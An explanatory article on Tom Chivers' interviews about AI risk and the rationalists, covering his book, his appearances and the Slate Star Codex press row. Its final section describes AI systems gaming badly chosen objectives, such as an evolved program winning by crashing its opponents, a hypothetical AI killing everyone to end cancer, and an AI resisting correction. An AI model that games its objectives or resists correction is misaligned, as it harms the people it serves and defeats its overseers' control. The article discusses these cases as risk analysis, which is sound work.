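# Tom Chivers' interviews and podcast appearances on AI risk and the rationalists

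## Chivers, his book and the record of his appearances

Tom Chivers is a British science journalist who wrote *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). The book is about the danger that advanced artificial intelligence may pose to humanity, and about the rationalists, a community that has worried about that danger for longer than almost anyone. Since 2018, when he was still writing it, he has discussed one or both subjects as a guest on podcasts and radio and in written interviews. In 2019 he also gave a talk at the Scottish Parliament on what AI might do to work, politics and privacy. Three of the interviews and the talk are available as text. The rest are mostly available as audio with a paragraph or two of show notes.

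Chivers has a philosophy degree. He joined the *Daily Telegraph* in 2007, left in 2014, and wrote about science for BuzzFeed UK from 2015 to 2018, according to the speaker's biography in Scotland's Futures Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the web page for his parliamentary seminar. He then went freelance and became science editor of UnHerd, a British comment website. The Royal Statistical Society gave him its award for statistical excellence in journalism in 2018 and 2020, and the Association of British Science Writers named him science writer of the year in 2021, according to the introduction to Clearer Thinking's *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022), an episode of a podcast hosted by the American mathematician and entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg. By spring 2023, Chivers had also been chief science writer of the *i* newspaper and was writing the daily briefing at Semafor, a news start-up,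 as Ian Leslie noted in *A.I. risk for dummies* (2023), an interview for his newsletter The Ruffian.

He has written two more books since the one on AI. *How to Read Numbers* (2021), with his cousin, the economist David Chivers, is a guide to statistics in the news. *Everything Is Predictable* (2024) is about Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should shift a probability. Most of his podcast appearances in 2024 were about that book, and he also discussed AI in some of them.

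### One book, two titles

*The AI Does Not Hate You* takes its title from a sentence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer whose essays did most to create the rationalist community. He wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it might use for something else. The publisher's June 2019 description of the audiobook opens with the full sentence. The book's original subtitle was *Superintelligence, Rationality and the Race to Save the World*.

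The book was later retitled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, with a new subtitle about superintelligent AI and the "geeks" hoping to rescue humanity's future. Podcast hosts were using the new name by February 2021, so interviews from before and after the change can seem to be about different books. Chivers told Greenberg in January 2022 that there was still no American edition.

The book's later title, *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, describes its contents better than the earlier one. The publisher, Weidenfeld & Nicolson, describes it as a book about a community of people trying to think rationally about intelligence, why they fear an AI apocalypse, and why they might be right or wrong. The audiobook description adds that readers should not expect guesses about how many jobs AI will take or what household technology will do in ten years.

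### The terms

The rationalists are people who try to reason more accurately, and who gather around the website LessWrong and in the San Francisco Bay Area. Chivers found it hard to say who counts as one, and in conversation with Greenberg he described the community as a set of concentric circles. At the centre are people who live in shared houses in Berkeley and earn their living inside the community, and at the edge are people who have read a few posts on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog. He thought most of the blog's readers would not call themselves rationalists.

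Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It shares many members with the rationalists, and its supporters give money to both anti-malaria charities and AI safety research.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's future. Chivers gave Leslie nearly the same definition, describing the second possibility as one in which humanity "is locked into a completely terrible state forever".

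Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. People often blur the two in conversation. Leslie, for example, described AGI as "super-powerful, generalised machine intelligence", which is closer to superintelligence. On artificial intelligence more broadly, Chivers thought the important question was whether a machine could do something that only humans could do before. He told his Scottish audience that they could skip the philosophical debate about what intelligence really is.

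### How he came to write it

Chivers told the story at greatest length to Greenberg, looking back over six to eight years. It starts with his *Telegraph* review of *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He dated the review to "about 2013", though the book came out in 2014. He had never considered AI risk before. By his own account, he was unusual among reviewers in understanding that Bostrom was describing the alignment problem, in which an AI might do precisely what people tell it to do and not what they want. Other reviewers joked about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Many of the reviews ran with pictures of the Terminator, and he had "a horrible feeling" that his own did too.

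Paul Crowley, a rationalist who worked at Google, then emailed Chivers to say he had understood the book and to suggest some reading. Chivers thought he had probably already stumbled on "Zombies! Zombies?", Yudkowsky's attack on the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that a being could be physically identical to a person yet not be conscious. He enjoyed its robust common sense. He then moved on to Slate Star Codex and, in about 2015, to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's very long series of essays on reasoning. He grew fond of them because they spiralled out of control, which he compared to tugging at a loose thread until the whole jumper comes apart. To explain why AI is a problem, he said, Yudkowsky had to explain what intelligence is, then how it differs from the human kind, and eventually had to build an entire worldview. Greenberg remarked that the essays also covered quantum mechanics.

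In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Chivers was by then at BuzzFeed and at "peak obsession" with the back catalogue of Slate Star Codex. A good part of his article about the match discussed the idea that the result marked real progress towards general AI. He was following a Facebook post by Yudkowsky, who had argued that Go requires something like intuition and can't be mastered by rote learning or brute calculation. Chivers has also said that he spoke to Yudkowsky for the piece.

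Chivers told Greenberg that what came next was "a very boring story about publishing". A literary agent had been taking him to lunch in central London and urging him to write a book, with no particular subject in mind. After the AlphaGo article, the agent suggested the rationalists. Chivers agreed, partly because he had already "downloaded" so much about them into his brain that a lot of the work would be easy. They pitched a proposal, and he flew to California, where he stayed in a "grim Airbnb above a nightclub" in Berkeley and found a few rationalists who would talk to him.

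This is Chivers' own recollection, told to an audience he knew was full of rationalists, but its outline fits the dates of his employment. Bostrom's book appeared in Chivers' last year at the *Telegraph*, and the Go match took place in his second year at BuzzFeed.

### The appearances

Chivers was still working on the book when Elizabeth Oldfield interviewed him for The Sacred, a podcast from the religion think tank Theos. The episode's page, Theos' *The Sacred 13 Tom Chivers* (2018), lists atheism, the value of truth, the British media and how to handle a row on Twitter among the topics, and mentions AI only as the subject of his next book. The audio is still available from the podcast's feed, The Sacred's *#13 Tom Chivers*. Two months later he went on UnHerd Radio to discuss his article on the risk of AI "becoming competent". The record of that programme is an entry in a podcast index,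 Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Tom Chivers*.

The book's publication led to a round of interviews in the summer of 2019. Monocle 24 included his in a compilation of the week's highlights on 22 June, so the full conversation must have aired a little earlier. The *Church Times*, an Anglican weekly, ran an extract from the book in a special issue on AI. In the accompanying podcast, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Madeleine Davies asked him how worried people should be.

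Unlike in his other appearances, Chivers did not discuss the possible end of humanity at the Scottish seminar that September, though he had published a book about it three months earlier. He spoke to members of the Scottish Parliament and their staff about automation and employment, faked videos and trust in politics, and the trade-off between medical research and the privacy of health records, topics he expected to interest them "from a governing point of view". The parliament's podcast page also has audio of the talk, Scottish Parliament's *Tom Chivers on Aritifical Intelligence* (2019); the misspelling is in the original title.

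In February 2021 the *New York Times* published a contentious article about Slate Star Codex, and within a week two podcasts had invited Chivers on to explain the affair. The hosts of The Content Mines wrote in their notes that the community had grown into, among other things, "a modern techno-fascist movement". The notes don't indicate whether Chivers agreed. Later that month he appeared on Two for Tea, where the main subject was AI.

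By 2024, Chivers was being interviewed about Bayes. The most detailed evidence that these interviews also covered AI is the running order of Curious Worldview Podcast's *It's Bayes All The Way Down... Probability & Bayes Theorem*, which gives almost nineteen minutes to Bayes, language models and AI. Breaking Math and Converging Dialogues also touched on AI. The Breaking Math notes mention AI-generated art and image recognition, which are quite different from the fears in his earlier book.

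| Date | Programme or publication, and host | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The Sacred, Elizabeth Oldfield | Truth, atheism, the media; the book in progress | Audio, show notes |
| 19 July 2018 | UnHerd Radio, Ayesha Hazarika | The risk from competent AI | Notes on Ivy.fm |
| 22 June 2019 | Monocle 24, Markus Hippi and Fernando Augusto Pacheco | The book | Notes on Ivy.fm |
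| 25 July 2019 | Church Times podcast, Madeleine Davies | How worried to be about AI | Audio, show notes |
| 11 September 2019 | Scotland's Futures Forum seminar, Clare Adamson MSP | Jobs, trust in politics, data | Transcript and audio of the talk |
| 18 February 2021 | The Content Mines, "Ryan and Luke" | Slate Star Codex and the *New York Times* | Show notes |
| 19 February 2021 | Rebel Wisdom | The same affair | Notes on Ivy.fm |
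| 28 February 2021 | Two for Tea, Iona Italia and Helen Pluckrose | AI risk, intelligence, the rationalists in person | Notes on Ivy.fm; shortened public version |
| 2021 | A weekly newsletter on global risks and new technology | The book's origin, AI risk, journalism | Full text |
| 13 January 2022 | Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg | Nerds and their opposites, belief, the rationalists | Transcript and audio |
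| 1 April 2023 | The Ruffian, Ian Leslie | AI as an existential threat | Edited transcript, part of it for subscribers |
| 7 May 2024 | Breaking Math | Bayes, with some AI | Notes on Ivy.fm |
| 20 June 2024 | Converging Dialogues, Xavier Bonilla | Bayes, with some AI | Notes on Ivy.fm |
| 9 July 2024 | Curious Worldview Podcast | Bayes, with a segment on AI | Show notes |

### Gaps, namesakes and bad transcription

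Ivy.fm lists 82 episodes under Chivers's name, but some only mention him and others feature different men with the same name. A 2012 episode of a *Doctor Who* podcast is apparently included because its show notes reproduce an encyclopedia article that cites one of his *Telegraph* pieces. The poet Tom Chivers gave a string of interviews in 2021 about *London Clay*, his book on the landscape beneath the city. The newest entry, from March 2026, is a BBC programme on the renewal of the BBC's charter, with Dr Tom Chivers of Goldsmiths, University of London. The science writer's latest listing as a guest is a *New Scientist* conversation about Bayes from October 2024. That is weak evidence that he has stopped giving interviews, because the index covers only podcasts and so has no entry for Leslie's newsletter.

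Chivers also co-hosts a podcast, The Studies Show, with the psychologist Stuart Ritchie. One episode was about the AI apocalypse. Listeners argued with it at length in the comments, and one called many mainstream positions on the risk "indistinguishable from quackery". The episode is not in the table because Chivers was a host, not a guest.

The public record of even the better-documented appearances is incomplete. The Futures Forum published the talk without the questions that followed. The free text of Leslie's interview stops when Leslie asks why people could not give every AI a rule against harming humans. Only subscribers can read Chivers's answer and his thoughts on switching an AI off, the reasons for optimism and his own family's future. The public version of the Two for Tea episode lasts under 28 minutes, but the last timestamp in its notes, for a segment on what the rationalists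 are like in person, is at nearly 54 minutes.

The Clearer Thinking transcript is the longest of these texts and needs the most careful reading. Some of its errors are easy to spot. It calls the blogger John Nerst "John Nurst", the AI researcher Katja Grace "Kathy Grace" and, at one point, the rationalist community the "reference community". Its "1000 hours" is almost certainly 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for effective altruists. Other errors reverse the meaning. Where Chivers explains the alignment problem, the transcript has "I wouldn't do what you told it", but he must have meant that an AI *would* do what you told it, very precisely. Where he discusses the rationalists' fear of journalists, it has "quite irrational paranoia". He had just explained why people who cannot predict which remark will get them into trouble learn to avoid the press altogether, so he very probably said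 "quite a rational paranoia".

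## What he said about the rationalists and the press

Chivers explained the rationalists to Greenberg mostly with ideas from two bloggers. The contrast between nerds and "wambs" and the idea of decoupling came from John Nerst, a Swede who writes the blog Everything Studies. He took "crony beliefs" from Kevin Simler, who wrote *The Elephant in the Brain* with the economist Robin Hanson.

### Nerds, wambs and decoupling

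A nerd, in Nerst's sense, is more interested in things and ideas than in people, cares more about being correct than about social harmony, and takes little notice of social norms. Nerst pointed out that these traits vary along a bell curve, so there must be people equally far from the middle on the other side, whom he called "wambs". Wambs prefer people to things, put harmony before correctness and express emotion more strongly. On Clearer Thinking, Chivers called himself a nerd and admitted that he used the word "wamb" "generally behind people's backs".

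He illustrated the difference with an old British row over disability benefits. As he remembered it, people were furious that tens of thousands of claimants had died within six weeks of the government declaring them fit for work. The number looked too big, so he checked, and found that the period covered six weeks on either side of the decision. Many of the claimants had died first, and officials had ended their benefits for that reason. When he pointed this out, people told him he was quibbling and that even one death was too many. Chivers thought there was a time for the emotional response, but that somebody still had to get the number right.

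Decoupling means judging a claim apart from its history, its associations and its moral context. Nerst took the term from psychology and changed its meaning somewhat. Chivers' main example was a February 2020 tweet by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote that it was one thing to deplore eugenics on moral grounds and another to conclude that it wouldn't work. "It works for cows, horses, pigs, dogs & roses," Dawkins added, and asked why humans should be different. The Oxford ethicist Rebecca Brown quotes the tweet in full in *Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality* (2022).

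Chivers (2020) had written about the row for UnHerd that month. He compared the phrase "By X, I don't mean Y" to a magic ritual. High decouplers believe that saying it separates an idea from its associations, but low decouplers hear Y anyway. Dawkins thought he had performed the ritual, but many of his readers heard "eugenics" and "work" and thought of Josef Mengele. Some told Chivers that Dawkins was literally in favour of eugenics, and Dawkins had to explain that he deplored it. Nerst's original case was a quarrel between the podcaster Sam Harris and Ezra Klein, then the editor of Vox, after Harris had interviewed Charles Murray about race and IQ. Harris thought he was discussing a hypothetical, while Klein thought nobody could separate Murray's ideas from a history in which people had used similar ones to justify slavery.

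This explains why some people misread Dawkins, but it doesn't explain every objection to him. A reader can separate facts from morals and still object that "work" is ambiguous, since a farmer decides what a cow is for and nobody has that authority over people. A reader can also ask why Dawkins raised the subject. Chivers noted in his article that, as far as he knew, Dawkins had never said.

Chivers told Greenberg that people are social animals and that there is "great value" in remembering the context of things. He did not claim that high decouplers were simply better thinkers. His own young children would sometimes say, "Look, Daddy, isn't that man enormously fat?" He respected their interest in the truth but wished they would do a bit more for social harmony. He thought the ideal person could decouple like a nerd and notice context like a wamb, but he didn't know how common such people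 were. Greenberg thought people could learn to switch between the two frames.

### Why the rationalists avoid reporters

Greenberg suggested that the community fears hatchet jobs because rationalists explain their ideas to journalists who ask for an interview, and the article is then about the community's oddest social customs. Chivers replied that he had put polyamory in his book too, because it was a real feature of the community and hard to leave out. Greenberg pointed out that polyamory is much more common among rationalists than in most of the world but still a minority practice. Chivers did not dispute this but said it depended on which of his concentric circles one counted, and neither man gave a figure.

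Chivers' own explanation was that rationalists are bad at predicting what will offend people. A rationalist might remark that the Wehrmacht was an efficient army with lessons to teach. Journalism is "a very wamby career choice", Chivers said, and a journalist may hear the remark as praise for the Nazis. The outrage seems arbitrary to the rationalist, because he made ten similar remarks last week and nobody minded. He can't tell which remarks will cause offence, so he can't protect himself by choosing his words, and he stops talking to journalists. Chivers thought the press must feel to rationalists like "a roving gang of sharks just outside the boat".

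In UnHerd in June 2020 he had given a second reason. The rationalists are easy to attack because they let people they disagree with join the conversation. Slate Star Codex and its forum had rules against shouting opponents down or calling them racist, which attracted commenters of all political views. A hostile reporter could go through thousands of comments, pick out a few appalling ones and present them as typical.

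Silence makes sense on these assumptions, but it leaves the story to the critics. In the same article, Chivers said he had encouraged people to talk to a *New York Times* reporter so that the piece would at least include some friendly voices. When he answered readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2021, he advised them to find journalists they trusted, because the journalist would decide how to frame the story whatever they said. He also thought it "incomplete" to believe that journalists are out to destroy people. When he writes about a charity that tells parents of autistic children not to vaccinate them, he said, he fully intends to damage it. One reader replied that this seemed to concede that journalists often are out to destroy people, but sincerely.

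The rationalists had been just as suspicious of Chivers. While he was researching the book, he went on the Slate Star Codex forum under his real name and invited questions. One member warned the others that he was planning a hatchet job. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, had spoken to Chivers and thought him reasonable, so he bet $1,000, payable to a charity of the winner's choice, that it would not be one. Chivers told Greenberg that Alexander proposed the bet, but he wrote in his earlier article that the man who expected a hatchet job proposed it and Alexander accepted. Alexander won in both accounts. A couple of years later the loser conceded on the forum and said he would pay. Chivers hoped the money had gone to GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, or to MIRI, Yudkowsky's AI research institute, for "maximum rationalist points".

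The warning hurt him a little at the time, because he thought of himself as quite a nice guy. He told Greenberg the suspicion was the first thing about the community that surprised him. Chivers has also said that Alexander, who had a reputation as the nicest man in the world, was stand-offish with him at first.

### Meeting them

Chivers was also surprised by the conversation at meetups in Berkeley and London. He expected people to ask after each other's children, but they ordered a pizza and went straight to AI risk, or to whether we are living in a simulation. The London meetup lasted an hour and a half, and the group spent about an hour of it agreeing on rules for the discussion, such as holding up a ball when you wanted to speak. Chivers, who makes jokes when he is nervous, felt like an idiot when they fell flat.

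Chivers also had to get used to the rationalists' bluntness. In Berkeley, a group that included the AI researcher Katja Grace asked why he wanted to write the book, and he gave two contradictory answers. Most people would have missed the contradiction or politely let it go, but a little later Grace asked him which answer he meant. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, told him that a book on the subject could be very good, then added that he was highly confident it would be good "if I could jump into your body and write it". Yudkowsky refused to be interviewed and would only answer technical questions by email. In one exchange he wrote that most people aren't smart enough to apply utilitarianism case by case and should follow rules, and Chivers felt that "most people" included him.

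He attributed this to the nerd's preference for correctness over harmony, not to hostility, and said he could enjoy it after an awkward half-hour. He thought it was a good way to run a social group, though he was only visiting for interviews. A newcomer who wanted to belong might find such remarks harder to take, a problem Greenberg raised when the conversation turned to how people form beliefs.

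### Crony beliefs

Simler's crony belief is one that a person holds partly for its social rewards, whether or not it is true. He compares the mind to a company in a corrupt town. Most of its employees are there to work, but one is the mayor's nephew, who spends the day checking the football scores. An outsider would sack him, not realising that he keeps the mayor friendly. Chivers applied this to climate change. One person's opinion makes almost no difference to the temperature in 2100, but a Republican in the American South who says climate change is real may lose friends. Social pressure can also favour a true belief. Chivers lived among liberals in north London, where it would have been "extremely socially awkward" to deny climate change, but he also believed in it on the evidence.

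Chivers and Greenberg looked for ways to spot a crony belief. Chivers would thank somebody who told him that the England match started at six, not five, but he would get annoyed at somebody who told him that world poverty was getting worse, which he took as a sign that his optimism about global trends was partly crony. He wasn't sure that his view of climate change was crony after all, because deniers didn't make him angry. Greenberg added two more signs: your group believes the thing while a rival group believes the opposite, and you would be embarrassed to tell your friends that you had changed your mind.

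They also agreed on a calculation that doesn't hold in general. Greenberg imagined an issue that splits the public evenly between two sides, and said an outsider should give each side at least a 50% chance of being wrong. Chivers extended this to crony beliefs as a whole, saying that on average "at least 50%" of them must be wrong.

Suppose some people believe a claim and everyone else believes the opposite. One camp must be wrong, so the share of people in error is at least the share in the smaller camp. If the camps are equal, half of people are wrong. If they split 80/20, 20% are wrong when the larger camp is right and 80% when it isn't. With more than two camps, the share in error can be much larger than the smallest camp. If three equal groups hold incompatible views, at least two-thirds of people are wrong.

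Chivers' claim is true of positions, since at least one of any two contradictory positions must be false. But he was talking about people's beliefs, and people don't divide evenly between positions. Even a figure of 50% would not support his conclusion that there is "a very, very high chance" of being wrong about a crony belief. It is still true that if people reward you for a belief whether or not it is true, the fact that you hold it is weak evidence for it, so it is worth checking the other evidence again.

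Simler, who had the rationalists in mind, suggested that a community could get round the problem by rewarding people for how they reach their beliefs: for showing their working, taking criticism calmly and admitting mistakes. Chivers liked the idea and hoped it was true, but joked that this might be a crony belief of his own.

Greenberg worried that if people win points for finding flaws in an argument, some will disagree just to win points, and others will keep quiet for fear of harsh criticism. He thought this happened on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Chivers said Greenberg was probably right, but that the point was to reward humility about one's own views. He described a technique for finding the "crux" of a disagreement, which he had learnt from Anna Salamon, a rationalist who teaches reasoning. If two people are arguing about school uniforms, and one supports them only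 because she thinks they reduce bullying, they can stop arguing about uniforms and find out whether bullying falls. This is a good way to settle an argument between two people who have already agreed to have one, but it does little for the people Greenberg worried were too intimidated to post.

### The *New York Times* and Slate Star Codex

In the summer of 2020, Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, contacted Chivers about an article he was writing on the blog Slate Star Codex. Chivers found Metz "totally reasonable", spoke to him on the record and was convinced, wrongly, that the piece would be broadly positive. Metz then told him that the newspaper's editors would not run it without the real name of the blogger, who wrote under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander. Alexander was a practising psychiatrist who did not want his patients to find the blog, and he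 also feared for his safety. He deleted the whole site in protest.

Chivers took Alexander's side in UnHerd that week and said he was a "huge fan" of the blog. One person had already phoned Alexander's clinic, pretending to be a patient, to try to get him fired, and others had told his friends to drop him. Chivers was generally wary of people who say the internet makes them unsafe, and he admitted that he had once worked out Alexander's surname from clues on the blog. But he saw no public interest in printing it, least of all in a friendly article.

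The New York Times published *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, an unfriendly article, in February 2021, after Alexander had left his job and begun blogging again under his full name. Metz mentioned the petition against naming Alexander, which more than 7,500 people had signed, and interviewed a computer scientist who worried that the blog was letting extremist views trickle into the technology industry. Alexander made four complaints in *Statement on New York Times Article*. The most serious was about a passage in which Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with" Charles Murray, who had proposed a link between race and IQ, and then that Alexander had elsewhere noted Murray's view that Black people are genetically less intelligent. The post in which Alexander agreed with Murray was about poverty, and he agreed with him on a guaranteed basic income. Alexander also objected to how Metz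 had presented his comments on feminists and on women in technology, and to the suggestion that he was linked to right-wing figures through acquaintances. He believed the newspaper was punishing him for having embarrassed it.

Metz defended his article in a March 2024 interview with the rationalist blogger Zack M. Davis, published as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (ZMD, 2024). He said that what he had written was true, that it was based on a great deal of reporting, and that the newspaper had fact-checked it. He said that Alexander and his readers often discussed race and intelligence, and that the article should include the view of people who think this dangerous as well as the view of those who think such questions should be open. On the surname, he said that Alexander was influential and that the newspaper withholds facts about influential people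 only for very strong reasons, such as danger in a war zone. He added that he had found the surname in less than five minutes, and he called the rules of psychiatry "his [Alexander's] issue, not mine".

*The Framers and the Framed*, on The Scholar's Stage, pointed out at the time that it is easy to confuse whether the newspaper should have named Alexander with whether it described his blog fairly. Metz has a case for naming him, since newspapers normally name the people they write about and Alexander's real name was not much of a secret. But Metz's five minutes of searching show only that a reader of the blog could find the psychiatrist. Alexander was worried that a patient who knew him as a psychiatrist might find the blog, which was harder before a famous newspaper connected his real name to it.

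Metz's defence of the Murray passage is weaker. Each sentence may be accurate, but together they invite readers to think that Alexander had endorsed Murray's views on race, when his post was about something else. When Davis put this to him, Metz said there were different ways to interpret it. Metz had also written that the journalist Kelsey Piper felt it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters. Piper told Davis she had said that she was no great fan of "both sides" journalism, which just finds one person with each opinion, and that journalists had a duty to work out the truth. She had suggested that Metz use survey data to check the claim that the blog led readers to the far right. Some journalists defended the article, including the technology writer Eric Newcomer, who mentions it in his *Weekend reading*.

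Chivers gave two interviews about the affair that week, and his hosts seem to have had very different views of it. Ivy.fm reproduces the notes for both. Rebel Wisdom called the article "widely criticised as an inaccurate hit piece" and presented the row as part of a crisis in journalism. The Content Mines, whose hosts had written of a "techno-fascist movement", told listeners that the subject was interesting but very confusing. Neither set of notes records what Chivers said, but he made his opinion clear elsewhere. A month later he told the Effective Altruism Forum that he was reluctant to give advice about the press after getting the Alexander affair "so badly wrong", and in 2022 he told Greenberg that he had felt protective of the rationalists, whom he thought the newspaper had treated harshly.

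The affair doesn't fit his theory of nerds and wambs very well. Metz had read the blog and, according to Chivers, admired it. The dispute began over the newspaper's rule about names, and explaining nerds to wambs would not have resolved that.

### A sympathetic outsider

Chivers told Greenberg that he was not a rationalist but "rationalist fond", and saw himself as "a sympathetic outsider" who translated the community's good ideas for everybody else. He said the book had changed his life. He argued differently and was less sure of his opinions. He had made friends among rationalists, effective altruists and prize-winning forecasters, though most of his friends were still journalists or people he had known since school. Someone from 80,000 Hours had recently told him over a drink how nervous everyone had been about the book. Chivers felt that the community had slightly welcomed him in because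 he hadn't written a hatchet job.

By his own and Greenberg's tests, Chivers' friendships with rationalists are a reason to check his opinion of them for cronyism. If he turned against their ideas, he would have to tell his new friends. Most of the friendships came after the book, so they can't explain why it is sympathetic, but they could have affected the interviews of 2021 and 2022. Unusually for a reporter discussing his sources, Chivers has also said that when he disagrees with Salamon or with Paul Crowley, the rationalist who first wrote to him, his first thought is that he is probably the one who is wrong.

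Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, predicted this objection in *Book Review*, published in October 2019. He called the book a triumph and expected critics to accuse Chivers of being a "closet rationalist". He replied that Chivers kept challenging the people he met, often with points that would have refuted their worldview if correct. He also thought the book was almost the only outsider's account to examine whether the rationalists' ideas were true, rather than how quirky or offensive they were.

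Aaronson is not a neutral judge. Chivers describes him in the book as a member of the community and gives a kind account of a row in 2014, when feminist bloggers attacked Aaronson for a comment about his terror of women as a young man. Chivers called the comment "thoughtful and rather sweet". Alexander had written 10,000 words in Aaronson's defence. When Alexander deleted his blog, Aaronson called him "the greatest Scott A. of the Internet" in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* and recommended Chivers' article on the affair. Chivers thanked Aaronson for the review in the comments and said he was honoured by it. Rationalists in general also received the book well, as a LessWrong member mentioned when advertising Chivers' question-and-answer session. They are not neutral either, so their approval is good evidence that they recognised themselves in the book but much weaker evidence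 that Chivers missed nothing unflattering.

His sympathy for the rationalists casts more doubt on some of his claims than on others. There is little reason to doubt the stories about Grace, Shlegeris and the London meetup, since they embarrass either him or his hosts. A writer whom the community distrusted would probably never have collected them. His comparisons between rationalists and other people are less reliable. He told Greenberg that rationalists seemed much better than most people at arguing productively, but he offered this as an outsider's impression. He went further in his UnHerd article, writing that the charges of racism and sexism against Alexander and the community were untrue, or relied on definitions that "95% or more of the population" would reject. He cited surveys showing that readers of Alexander's blog were well to the left of the average American or Briton, but he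 gave no source for the 95%.

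## His case that AI could be dangerous without malice

When Leslie asked why an AI would want to destroy humanity, Chivers said it was a reasonable question and the hardest part of the subject to grasp. His answer was that the AI wouldn't have to want anything of the kind. The fear, he said, is "not that the AI becomes malicious, it's that it becomes competent". The argument behind this has four premises:

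- An AI pursues the goal its designers give it, usually a number to maximise.
- That goal can differ from what the designers want.
- Greater intelligence does not lead the AI to correct the goal.
- The more capable the AI is, the more harm the difference can do.

The second premise is the alignment problem. If all four premises are true, a very capable AI could do enormous damage without any fault in its reasoning. On Clearer Thinking, Chivers said each idea was easy enough to accept, and that people balk at the conclusion because it feels like science fiction. But a conclusion can be much less certain than any of its premises. If the four premises are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

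### Winning by crashing the opponent

Chivers' favourite evidence for the first two premises was a game of noughts and crosses on a huge board. He told Leslie that researchers had bred programs to play it by letting the winners reproduce. One program chose a square trillions of places off the board. Its opponents tried to model a board that size, ran out of memory and crashed, so it won by default. In another task, the researchers wanted a creature that could travel from one point to another. They hoped it would grow legs, but the winner was a very tall tower that fell over in the right direction.

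*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, includes both stories in a collection of anecdotes from people who evolve programs. The game was played in a student tournament at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The board had no edge, and a player needed five in a row to win. Most students entered conventional search programs, but the winning trick came from a neural network one entrant had evolved. The tower came from Karl Sims's work on virtual creatures in the 1990s. Chivers merged the two into one recent experiment and gave the board "hundreds of squares", but he had the main point right.

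His wording is misleading where he says the program "realised" that a distant move would crash its opponents. The network had no information about its opponents' memory. Versions of it that made distant moves won more games, so the selection process kept them. This supports Chivers' case, because it means a system can exploit a badly chosen target without any cunning. But such exploits do little harm when people can see them and change the rules. Sims, for example, dealt with his towers by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

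Chivers connected these cases with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If a government rewards schools for the number of pupils with grades A to C, teachers concentrate on pupils at the border between C and D and neglect the rest. Teachers know what the government really wants, and most of them care about it too, but Chivers argued that an AI might not care at all.

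In an interview published in 2021, he also used YouTube as an example, saying that its algorithm maximises clicks or attention and suggests more and more radical videos until viewers end up with conspiratorial views. Later research gives this little support. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. It found that most of the audience for extremist channels was a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, while people who didn't subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) compared real users with bots that started from the same viewing histories and then only followed recommendations.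 On average, the bots saw less partisan material than the people did.

YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to promote borderline content less, so neither study rules out a stronger effect before then. YouTube is still a fair example of a company using clicks as a stand-in for what viewers value, but it doesn't illustrate the harm Chivers had in mind very well.

### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

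Chivers cited Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He used it to answer the common objection that a superintelligent machine would notice that its goal was stupid. In Bostrom's illustration, the owners of a paperclip factory tell the AI running it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. In Chivers' version, which has a nobler goal, an AI asked to rid the world of cancer might kill everybody by hacking nuclear missile silos, because that is easier than medicine and would also leave no cancer cells.

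Chivers once summarised Bostrom's thesis as the claim that an AI's goals "are not related to its level of intelligence". Bostrom's own claim was weaker. It was about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. A brilliant machine devoted to paperclips could exist even if every training method in use produced machines that cared about people. To show a real danger, Chivers also needs evidence that training tends to produce goals the engineers didn't intend, so the noughts-and-crosses story matters more to his case than the paperclip example.

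He told Leslie that evolution offers a parallel. It favors having as many descendants as possible, but it gave people a taste for sex and sweet food. People who understand this still use contraception, so understanding where a goal came from doesn't make anyone adopt the purpose behind it.

The parallel also weakens Chivers' first premise, that an AI is "just maximising the number that you put in its reward function". Humans don't maximise what evolution selected them for, but have many conflicting desires. If training works like evolution, an AI might also end up with conflicting desires. It could be just as hard to control, but it would look much less like a machine pursuing a single goal.

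### The broom and the Terminator

Chivers preferred to illustrate AI risk with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", as Disney told it in *Fantasia* (1940), rather than with the *Terminator* films, in which Skynet fights a war against humanity. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full, and when Mickey chops it up with an axe, the splinters become more brooms. The broom bears Mickey no malice and is only doing the job he gave it, because he never told it when to stop.

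Chivers made this comparison on Two for Tea. The show notes on Ivy.fm list nearly ten minutes on it and link to both halves of the film sequence, but they don't include his argument. The Church Times podcast page has no transcript, though the newspaper printed an extract from his book *AI* the same week. In it, Chivers (2019) used the broom to explain why an AI might resist correction.

The explanation depends on expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by probability. Chivers scored the choices of Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. Getting home is worth 10, running aground 0, and hearing the song adds 1. If Odysseus blocks his ears, he gets 10. If he listens while free to steer, he runs aground and gets at most 1. If he has his crew tie him to the mast, he gets 11. He has them tie him up because he expects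 the song to change what he wants, and he judges that change by what he wants now.

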